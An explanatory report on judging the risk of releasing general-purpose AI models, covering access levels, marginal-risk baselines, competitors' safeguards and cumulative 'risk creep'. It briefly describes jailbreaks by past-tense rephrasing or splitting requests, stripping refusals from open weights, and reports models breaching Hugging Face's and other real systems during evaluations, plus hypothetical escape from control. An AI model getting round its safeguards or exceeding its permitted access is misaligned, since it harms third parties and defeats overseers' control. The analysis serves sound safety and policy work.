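# Assessing the risk of releasing a general-purpose AI model when its downstream uses and marginal harm are uncertain

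## What is decided when a general-purpose model is released?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing software, answering questions in chemistry or operating a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Releasing a model means giving access to people outside the company that built it. The company must decide who gets access, through what channel and under which restrictions, before anyone has seen what those people will do with the model.

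A hypothetical developer has a new model that is slightly better than those people can already use. In its tests, volunteers with the model did slightly better on laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a biological weapon than volunteers with only a search engine, but the difference might be noise. The developer forecasts between a hundred thousand and a hundred million users. Other companies will build products on the model, and some users will alter it, in ways the developer hasn't thought of.

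OpenAI faced this kind of decision in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. It planned to put the model's weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers) online so that anyone could download and run it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind dangerous biology, and that rival open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. It also reports that OpenAI's testers concluded the release could add new biological capabilities. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), even versions that OpenAI had deliberately retrained for harm fell short of its thresholds for high capability.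 OpenAI published the weights. Its tests measured what the model knows, but not how many people would download it for that knowledge.

### Why no one can list the uses in advance

A drug company applies for approval to treat specific conditions at specific doses, and an aircraft maker certifies a design for specific weights, speeds and altitudes. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for other conditions, and pilots sometimes exceed the limits, but it is still clear what the tests covered.

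A general-purpose model has no equivalent document because of how developers make it. They first train the model to learn patterns from a very large collection of text, images and other data, often by predicting the next word, and then refine it to give useful answers. Engineers do not write in each ability separately, and developers cannot always predict which behaviours a new model will show. A user can then put the model to a new purpose with a sentence of ordinary language. A company can also add software that gives the model memory, a web browser and permission to act. By then, products in healthcare, finance and education are built on a handful of models, and no single regulator or developer can see all of these products.

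Tests before release therefore cover only a sample of a model's possible uses, and nobody knows the full range. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which people got past a model's trained refusals by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In another study, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. Their rate of errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the original models. The second study is more worrying for a release decision because it involved no attack, only the sort of change in tone that any customer might make to a chatbot.

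### The release options

Developers can release a model at different levels of access, though public argument often treats release as a choice between "open" and "closed". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels between the two ends, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) later rejected the two-way choice as a false dichotomy. The current version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels, from a model that outsiders cannot access to one released with its training data and code, without limits on use. For a decision about risk, the options differ mainly in what the developer can still do after release.

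| Form of access | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use, if it keeps records | Everything | The whole model, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Vetted partners | Who the users are and what they ask | The model, its filters, the list of partners | One partner's access, or everyone's |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Requests and answers, but little of what people do with the answers | The model, its filters, the limits on use | Accounts or the whole service, but no answer already given |
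| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the data with which customers retrain the model | The same, plus the rules on retraining | Any customer's version |
| Open weights | Only what users choose to publish or report | Future versions, which users may ignore | No copy that someone has downloaded |

Even when a company keeps a model for internal use, staff run it on real work and outsiders know little about it. Leading companies have more capable systems in house than any they sell. Theft of the weights would turn internal use into open release, without the precautions a legitimate publisher might take. Bengio and colleagues report no publicly confirmed case of such a theft up to December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

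In a vetted-partner release, the developer gives access only to a short list of organisations it has checked. Zhang notes that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in this way because of what it could do in cyberattacks. This approach can give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release, compares giving each new model to defenders first with giving it to everyone at once. Releasing to defenders first did better in 80 to 95 per cent of simulated draws. The simulation assumes that attackers stay one generation behind for as long as the head start lasts, but real attackers may have other suppliers. The developer normally chooses the partners, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving this job to regulators and sorting users by purpose.

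A developer can give the public access to a model through its own servers, either in an application such as a chatbot or through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model (an API). In both cases the developer keeps the weights and can quickly tighten filters, close an account, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the service down. It can also mark the model's output so that others can recognise it as machine-made. Users still sometimes get around these controls and obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. A developer that serves another company's product also may not know what the product is for, even though it sees the traffic.

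Providing access to a model through a server is not fully reversible either. Another developer can train its own model on the answers, and shutting down the service does not remove that model. This technique is called distillation, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers retrain the model on their own data while the weights remain on the developer's servers. The developer can still monitor use and cut off access, but the model in use is not exactly the one it tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The document is about open models, but the mechanism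 is the same wherever the retraining happens.

Publishing the weights gives up all of these controls at once and cannot be undone (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Anyone can copy the file, alter it and pass it on. Someone with the skill to strip out the refusals can share the result with thousands of people who lack that skill. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined one will find another copy. If the developer fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. Licences do not restore control either. *Beyond the Binary* mentions the allegation that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

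A developer can withhold a model's weights now and publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. That justifies taking longer to decide on open weights than on any other option in the table. It does not settle whether to publish them, because waiting also has downsides.

Publishing a model also does not immediately make it usable by everyone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from people's ability to run it. It estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers, while small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Tse and colleagues infer that the misuse risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is probably right for people who want to retrain such a model in private,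 but it is less convincing for people who only want to use one, since they can rent the chips by the hour or use a company that hosts the model, altered or not.

### What the developer does not know

*Downstream use* is everything done with a model after release, whether by users, companies building on it or people who modify it. *Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks. *Uplift* is how much having the model improves a person's success at a harmful task.

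Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Absolute risk* is the total risk once the model is released, regardless of how much existed before. *Marginal risk* is the risk the release adds to a stated baseline, which is the state of the world or the set of tools used for comparison. A model that joins three equally capable rivals may add almost nothing to a total that is already high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers do not agree on the baseline, so two of them can report different marginal risks for similar models.

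When deciding whether to release a model, the developer doesn't know how much it would help a single misuser, how many people would try to misuse it, or what those people would have done if the developer had not released it. People often confuse these three unknowns. The volunteer test at the start addresses only the first.

Invented figures can show how much the added harm depends on the last two. Suppose an amateur with a search engine succeeds at some harmful project in 1 attempt out of 100, and with the new model in 2. If 50 people a year make an attempt, the model adds one success every two years. If 5,000 people do, it adds 50 successes a year. Now suppose that they would all otherwise have used a rival model that already raises the rate to 1.9 in 100. With 50 attempts a year, the release then adds one success every twenty years. The highest of these estimates is a thousand times the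 lowest, although the new model's success rate is the same in all three, so more laboratory testing of the model would not narrow the range.

The unknowns also affect each other. An easy interface may draw in malicious users who would never have tried with a search engine, and Solaiman and colleagues make this point about those with little computer skill. Safeguards may deter mainly the less capable users, so that attempts fall while the average success rate rises. The answer to the third question also changes with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, at the end of 2025, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. A leading developer that withholds its weights may therefore delay the open release of similar capabilities by months, which can be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

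### Two ways to be wrong

If the developer releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, most of the harm falls on people who never used it and had no say, and if the weights are open, the developer cannot stop the harm from continuing. People tend to notice this mistake more than the mistake of withholding a useful model, because incident databases don't record the work that others would have done with it. A hospital, safety researcher or speaker of a minority language who would have adapted the model cannot simply build another, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

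Governments face a version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this passage in support of openness but omit the condition about capability. That condition matters most, because the developer is still trying to find out whether the model meets it.

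Testing may never answer that question clearly. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale, would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction.

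## What is marginal risk measured against?

Measuring marginal risk means comparing a release with a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for making that comparison ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). The paper focuses on open weights, but most of the method works for any form of access. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish open models, and many of the others worked at universities.

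### Six steps, applied to fake sexual images

An analyst first specifies one threat by stating who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because finding a flaw in a program and writing malware need separate analyses. One case Kapoor and colleagues work through is the making of sexual images of real people without their consent. Individuals and loosely organised groups make these images, for example on Reddit and Telegram. Their victims are both public figures and people they know.

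Next, the analyst works out how much of this harm happens without open models. People used Photoshop for it long before image generators existed, and face-swapping software came later. One Telegram bot using these older techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

The analyst then lists the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. Efforts to discourage the software itself have achieved less, because it runs on ordinary computers and people can get it in several ways.

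The analyst looks for evidence that open models make things worse only at the fourth step. There was plenty of such evidence for these images. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict specific people, and an unskilled person can use a shared version far more easily than Photoshop. A company that serves an image model can block these requests, but people who download an open model can easily get round the blocks. There had already been several incidents with real victims.

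The fifth step is to judge how easily society could defend itself against the added harm. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Platforms can still remove the harmful images and versions of the models tailored to producing them. Legislators have proposed penalties, though anonymous and encrypted channels would make these hard to enforce.

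Finally, the analyst writes down the uncertainties and assumptions. One conclusion in this case is that people will keep misusing the models already in circulation, however well developers protect future ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk of this kind. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that an attacker had succeeded with an open model. When they gave a piece of faulty code to ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2, both models found the flaw. Keeping a model closed would not clearly have helped, since a company that sees such a request can't easily tell whether the person wants to repair the code or attack it.

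That low estimate dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. It may well have been right for Llama 2, but a developer can't apply it to a model like Anthropic's Mythos without repeating the steps.

### What earlier studies left out

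Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, on how fully they covered the six steps. Only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step. The other six were weakest at the fourth step, where four gave no evidence that open models add risk and two gave some.

The studies mainly lacked comparisons with existing information and defences. A study of pandemic pathogens did not compare a model's help with what people can find online, and it left out existing controls on buying the raw materials. Another study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not count the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that have to evade moderation. Kapoor and colleagues expect that cost to be much larger than the cost of writing. A study of personalised scam emails contained little on how well email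 services' existing protections work.

The complete study gives an example of a measured baseline. Its researchers found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They also gave evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, so they could link this new material to a particular release.

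Kapoor and colleagues surveyed only seven studies and picked them without requiring that they compare open models with anything. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. Their survey supports the claim that nobody has shown the added risk to be large, which does not mean that the added risk is small. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

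The six steps also leave out part of the release decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The method covers only known kinds of misuse.

### One model against five baselines

Policymakers have taken up the idea of marginal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. For fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues likewise compared open models as a group with older tools such as Photoshop.

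A developer has to decide whether to release one model when other models are already on people's laptops. The next open image model adds a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, but it may add almost none compared with the image models that people have already downloaded.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including the state of the world in a past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that people succeed at some harmful task in 12 out of 100 attempts with a new model, and that testers have also measured the success rate under each baseline.

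| Baseline | Successes in 100 attempts | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2 | 10 |
| Today's tools, without AI | 3 | 9 |
| The developer's previous model | 7 | 5 |
| One competitor's model | 9 | 3 |
| The best model now available | 11 | 1 |

If the developer treats an increase of 5 or more as dangerous, the model counts as dangerous on the first three baselines but not on the last two. With 1,000 attempts a year, 120 succeed once everyone uses the new model, whichever baseline is chosen. The release appears to cause 100 of those successes on the first baseline and 10 on the last.

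A baseline without AI shows what AI as a whole has changed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes breaking an attack into parts and estimating each part as if nobody had language models, using historical rates, incident reports and specialists' judgement. Researchers then estimate the same parts with AI and compare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage, and defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. A government can use these estimates to judge how far AI has changed the threat, but they don't measure how much risk a developer would add by releasing one more model. Harm from an AI system that escapes its operators' control cannot happen without AI, so this method counts all of it as added.

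A baseline fixed in a past year leaves out every later change, including those unrelated to AI. In the table, the difference between 2 and 3 successes represents whatever has improved since 2021 apart from AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. Because the baseline stays the same, a developer can compare results from 2025 and 2027 directly. But it gets harder to recreate in a test, because volunteers limited to a search engine now find AI-written answers at the top of the results.

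The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to measure because the developer can run the same tests on both models. The UK's AI Safety Institute made this comparison in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the comparison leaves out any risk that the previous model introduced. If that model was the first to make some attack practical, its successor can be just as dangerous and still appear to add no risk.

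A competitor's model is much harder to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may have to rely on a rival's published claims, which can be exaggerated or based on different tests, and may not know all of the rival's safeguards. Companies find it difficult to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely required them.

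The best model already available is the baseline closest to the developer's actual decision, because misusers would turn to it if the new model stayed unreleased. Its success rate has to reflect what misusers can achieve with it. For example, it may succeed in 11 of 100 attempts in a laboratory with its refusals switched off, but in only 4 of 100 for a misuser who has to work around its filters. If the new model succeeds in 12 of 100 in the same laboratory test and is released with open weights, misusers get that full rate. The release then adds 8 successes per 100 attempts, rather than the 1 suggested by the laboratory comparison.

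An estimate of marginal risk also holds only while the baseline stays the same. If the company that serves the best existing model later tightens its filters, an open release that added little risk at first will then add more.

When a developer is choosing between forms of access, Kapoor and colleagues also suggest comparing open weights with the same model hosted on the developer's own servers. This isolates the risk that publishing the weights would add. They warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe.

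### OpenAI's 2021 tools and Meta's "uniquely enable"

Two companies' policies use very different baselines. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework measures biological and chemical risks against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to those tools. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the baseline includes nothing like today's chatbots. The new model in the table adds 10 successes in 100 attempts over this baseline and would probably count as High. That would be true even if rivals had already released equally capable models, although a separate clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response.

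Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. According to Williams and colleagues, a model meets Meta's "critical" threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. They find it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

Taken literally, this threshold is very hard to reach. The new model in the table would not be critical on any of the five baselines, because some attempts succeed even with the tools of 2021. The test also gives a strange result when two companies release equally dangerous models at the same time. If each model alone would raise successes from 2 to 12, neither is unique, because misusers could use the other, so neither is critical. Meta may well interpret its own words less strictly, but a regulator can't rely on that.

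Chen and Alaga (2025) describe the difference in general terms in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. OpenAI's 2021 tools are a pre-AI baseline, and Meta's test in effect uses a post-AI one. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

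Company policies describe the baseline differently. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft compares a model with other available tools and information, including current open-weight models. Amazon's policy refers to "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include rival models. A "pre-AI" baseline also needs a date. Chen and Alaga give 2023-level technology as an example, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 by March of that year, so a 2023 baseline can already include a capable chatbot.

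Chen and Alaga worry mainly that post-AI baselines can make every model look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and rejects the concept of marginal risk. It argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the whole. But a developer's share of the total differs from the change in risk that its release causes. If ten companies offer the same dangerous ability, each may bear a tenth of the responsibility, yet withdrawing any one model might prevent no harm. A developer's share matters for assigning blame or setting rules for the whole industry, but predicting the effect of a single release requires estimating the change in risk.

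### The case for measuring the difference

Marginal risk measures only what the developer's decision changes. In the example, withholding the new model prevents about 10 successes in 1,000 attempts if misusers can turn to the best existing model. A developer that cites the 2021 baseline and claims to have prevented 100 overstates its effect tenfold. Withholding the model also denies legitimate users all of its benefits. By the same reasoning, a model that only repeats public knowledge adds little marginal risk. Open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but Kapoor and colleagues note that this information is already on the internet.

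Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues consider absolute risk hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, whereas comparisons can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems that replace an existing process. Often nobody can say what the correct outcome would have been, but evaluators can still compare the new system with the old process.

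A little algebra shows why this works. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm of a success. Write N for the number of attempts, p₀ and p₁ for the chance of success before and after the release, and D for the harm of each success. The release then adds

N × (p₁ − p₀) × D.

Tests can estimate p₀ and p₁. The developer may not know N or D, but both cancel out of the proportional change in expected harm, p₁ / p₀. In the example, the new model multiplies expected harm by 6 compared with 2021 and raises it by about 9 per cent compared with the best current model, whether there are fifty attempts a year or five thousand.

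The cancellation fails if the release changes the number of attempts. Suppose the new model is free and easy to use, and attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year. Successes then rise from 110 to 360, although the success rate increases by only one percentage point. A developer that measures only the success rate would miss almost all of the increase in successes. Proportions alone can also mislead, because a sixfold increase in a very small harm may matter less than a 9 per cent increase in a large one.

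European transport regulation has a rule that looks similar, called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). It requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the overall level of risk, so a new tram line may do worse on one hazard if it makes up for this on others.

GAMAB supports current AI practice less than it seems to. It allows no overall increase in risk, so the new model, with 12 successes, would fail even against the best model now available, with 11. AI policies typically tolerate increases that the company judges small. GAMAB also requires new systems to match good existing ones, while a post-AI baseline includes the models that enable the most risk, which makes the comparison easier to pass. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it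 lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A new train also often replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually adds to those already available, and misusers can combine models or pick the one that suits them best. Williams and colleagues find a closer parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. They add that these laboratories, unlike AI developers, operate under strict regulatory oversight.

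### Proposals for stating the baseline

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes the choice between fixed historical standards and marginal assessments as unresolved. Fixed standards are clear and consistent, but they could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Marginal assessments adapt to changing conditions but can let risk rise gradually. The Forum suggests that common practices across the industry may help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed the comparability of such measurements as an open problem in April 2026.

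Tse and colleagues make the most specific proposal of 2026, which covers open-weight models. Developers would compare each release with existing tools and proprietary models, then choose precautions based on how it compares with the closed frontier, the most capable models whose weights are not public. A release above that frontier would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level would need standardised tests and shared safety guidance. One well below it would need only simplified tests and industry self-governance.

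This gives developers a rule they can apply, and it spares small open projects a heavy burden. But as closed models improve, a model that needs an outside audit this year could qualify for the lightest treatment two years later without having become any less dangerous. The rule also compares capabilities without accounting for the filters and monitoring on closed frontier models, so an open model that only matches them can still give misusers something they could not get before. Tse and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in their framework, arguing that open-weight models should trigger precautions at a lower level of capability than closed ones. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the model's access to tools or the form of release.

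Chen and Alaga's simpler recommendation, which fits any form of access, is that developers should state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. In practice, developers would also have to give the year, the tools the comparison group could use and whether the models' refusals were switched on. Better still, they could publish the success rates. A regulator can work out both the effect of AI since 2021 and the effect of the latest release from the figures 2, 11 and 12, but can work out neither from a statement that the model poses "no significant marginal risk".

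## Can many small additions make an unacceptable total?

Suppose a company's filters limit misusers of its model to 4 successes in 100 attempts at a harmful task. A rival then publishes an equally capable model without filters, and misusers succeed with it 11 times in 100. If all the misusers switch to the rival's model, the first company's filters no longer prevent any of this harm.

However, the filters turn away some legitimate biologists and security researchers, and they take money and staff time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Frustrated customers may also leave for the rival, whose model could be less safe for everything else, including medical advice. Strict safeguards on one model could then raise the total harm.

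The same reasoning applies to withholding a model altogether. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) extends it to AI development as a whole. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

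### What three companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The wording has changed a good deal since 2023.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework includes a clause, absent from the first version in 2023, under which OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

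OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. When it classified its Astra model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new framework in posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the clause appears to remain in force.

Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 made some protections depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still lets it lower the security around a model's weights if the model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. This is easier to defend than relaxing filters, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when an equivalent is free to download.

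Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting government. By May 2025 it said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

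Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, does not repeat that permission. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it promises to maintain or improve its current protections against misuse for known types of chemical and biological weapons. But it has dropped an earlier commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability.

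Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their protections.

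City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the change similarly. The policy gives Anthropic more room than that, because the commitment to stop does not apply if Anthropic lacks clear evidence of its own lead, even if no competitor has released anything. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but nobody outside the company could show that it had broken such a promise.

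### Would misusers really switch?

Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which misuse stays at the same level when a company lowers its safeguards to match a rival's. Misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two models together. They question whether misusers always know about the rival's model or can switch easily, and think it unlikely that using both models gains them nothing. These are judgements rather than measurements, but a small calculation shows how much depends on them.

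Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt the task described above. Of these, 600 know about the unfiltered model and can run it, and they succeed 66 times. The other 400 use the filtered model and succeed 16 times, for a total of 82 successes. If the company removes its filters, everyone succeeds at the higher rate and the total rises by 28, or about a third, to 110. This happens even though the company's model is no more capable than the one that was already free to download. If combining the two models raised the success rate to 15 in 100, and everyone combined them, the total would reach 150.

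A terrorist may choose the best-known model rather than the most useful one, and switching from a chatbot to an open model can take hardware and some technical skill. A state programme would probably manage this, so a company's filters make little difference to it once an equivalent open model exists. Amateurs are less likely to find the alternative, and filters stop them most reliably. The argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards is therefore least convincing for amateurs, the main group the safeguards protect against.

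How long the rival's model will stay unprotected also matters. A rival that hosts its model can repair its filters within days, but nobody can recall published weights. If a company publishes its own weights because a competitor's chatbot is easy to trick, people can still misuse those weights after the competitor has fixed its chatbot.

### Harms that grow with each user or each model

The argument about switching assumes that someone is looking for a dangerous model, but many of the people an AI model harms are not looking for anything dangerous. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice, help with suicide and the delusions that some people call "AI psychosis". These harms depend on how many people use a poorly protected model, and those people are no safer because another such model exists.

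For example, a rival's chatbot might have 10 million users and seriously harm 1 in 100,000 of them each year, which is 100 people. A larger company has 100 million users, but its safeguards keep the rate to 1 in a million, so it also harms 100 people a year. If the larger company drops to the rival's standard, it harms 1,000 people a year, and the combined total rises from 200 to 1,100. The fact that an equally unsafe chatbot already existed would not excuse the change.

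The same arithmetic can support a release. If the safer company launches a better product and draws 5 million users away from the rival, the total falls from 200 to 155. A company that makes this case has to show where its new users come from, because people new to chatbots would add to the harm.

The risk of accidents caused by the AI systems themselves also adds up. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its operators' control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2 per cent, assuming they fail independently. Williams and colleagues also suggest that several escaped systems might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code, although this is speculation.

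Smaller real incidents have already occurred at more than one company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. These incidents happened before or outside ordinary public release, so they are weak evidence of how often released models would do the same. But Anthropic's breaches clearly added to OpenAI's rather than replacing it.

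### Judging a rival from outside

Even where the argument about switching holds, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. It can download and test an open-weight model, but it has much less evidence about a model that runs on a rival's servers.

Safeguards are harder to judge than capabilities. A tester who gets a harmful answer from a rival's chatbot has shown that the model didn't refuse, but can't tell whether the rival's staff would have noticed a series of such requests and closed the account. Companies keep some protections secret so that attackers can't study them, and two companies can protect equally well by different methods. Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

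The company must then decide whether relaxing its safeguards would add a "meaningful" amount of risk, in OpenAI's wording, or a "small" amount, in Anthropic's 2025 wording. Neither clause gives a figure. The people making this judgement work for a company that saves money if it relaxes its safeguards. If they overrate the rival's model or underrate the rival's safeguards, they will relax protections that were still reducing risk.

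Better information would help. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September 2026 for common measurements and incident reporting. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin evaluating its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Rivals could rely on such findings more than on a company's own claims if the assessors publish enough detail and examine other developers in a comparable way.

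### Seventeen steps of 5 per cent

Suppose every company measures risk perfectly, follows its policy honestly, and treats an increase of less than 10 per cent over the current level of risk as immaterial. If seventeen leading models come out one after another, and each adds 5 per cent to the risk left by the last, all seventeen pass the test.

The total after n releases is the starting risk times 1.05ⁿ. With the starting risk set at 100, it grows as follows.

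| Release | Total risk afterwards | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5 |
| 5 | 128 | 6 |
| 10 | 163 | 8 |
| 17 | 229 | 11 |

After seventeen releases that each add 5 per cent, the total is about 2.3 times its starting level. The last release adds more than twice as much as the first, but both count as 5 per cent because the test compares each release with the level just before it. Four companies each releasing a leading model twice a year would reach the seventeenth release in a little over two years.

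The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". It is not inevitable. If better defences cut the risk by 3 per cent between releases, the total would rise by only 37 per cent over the seventeen steps. A model that mostly helps defenders could lower the total. The example shows only that limiting the increase at each step does not limit the total.

Companies would also struggle to detect steps of this size. If misusers succeed in 11 attempts out of 100 with the best existing model, a 5 per cent increase raises that to 11.55. A study would need about 50,000 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference, based on the standard formula for comparing two success rates. Studies with human volunteers are far smaller. A finding of "no material increase" may therefore mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

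Standards can also fall suddenly. Suppose five companies each block 90 per cent of harmful requests, and one of them cuts its rate to 40 per cent to win customers. If the other four compare themselves with that company, each may decide at about the same time that its own strict filters no longer achieve much. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would stop it from offering less protection than the company that moved first, but it could still drop to 41 per cent. Any further limit would have to come from the requirement not to raise overall risk meaningfully.

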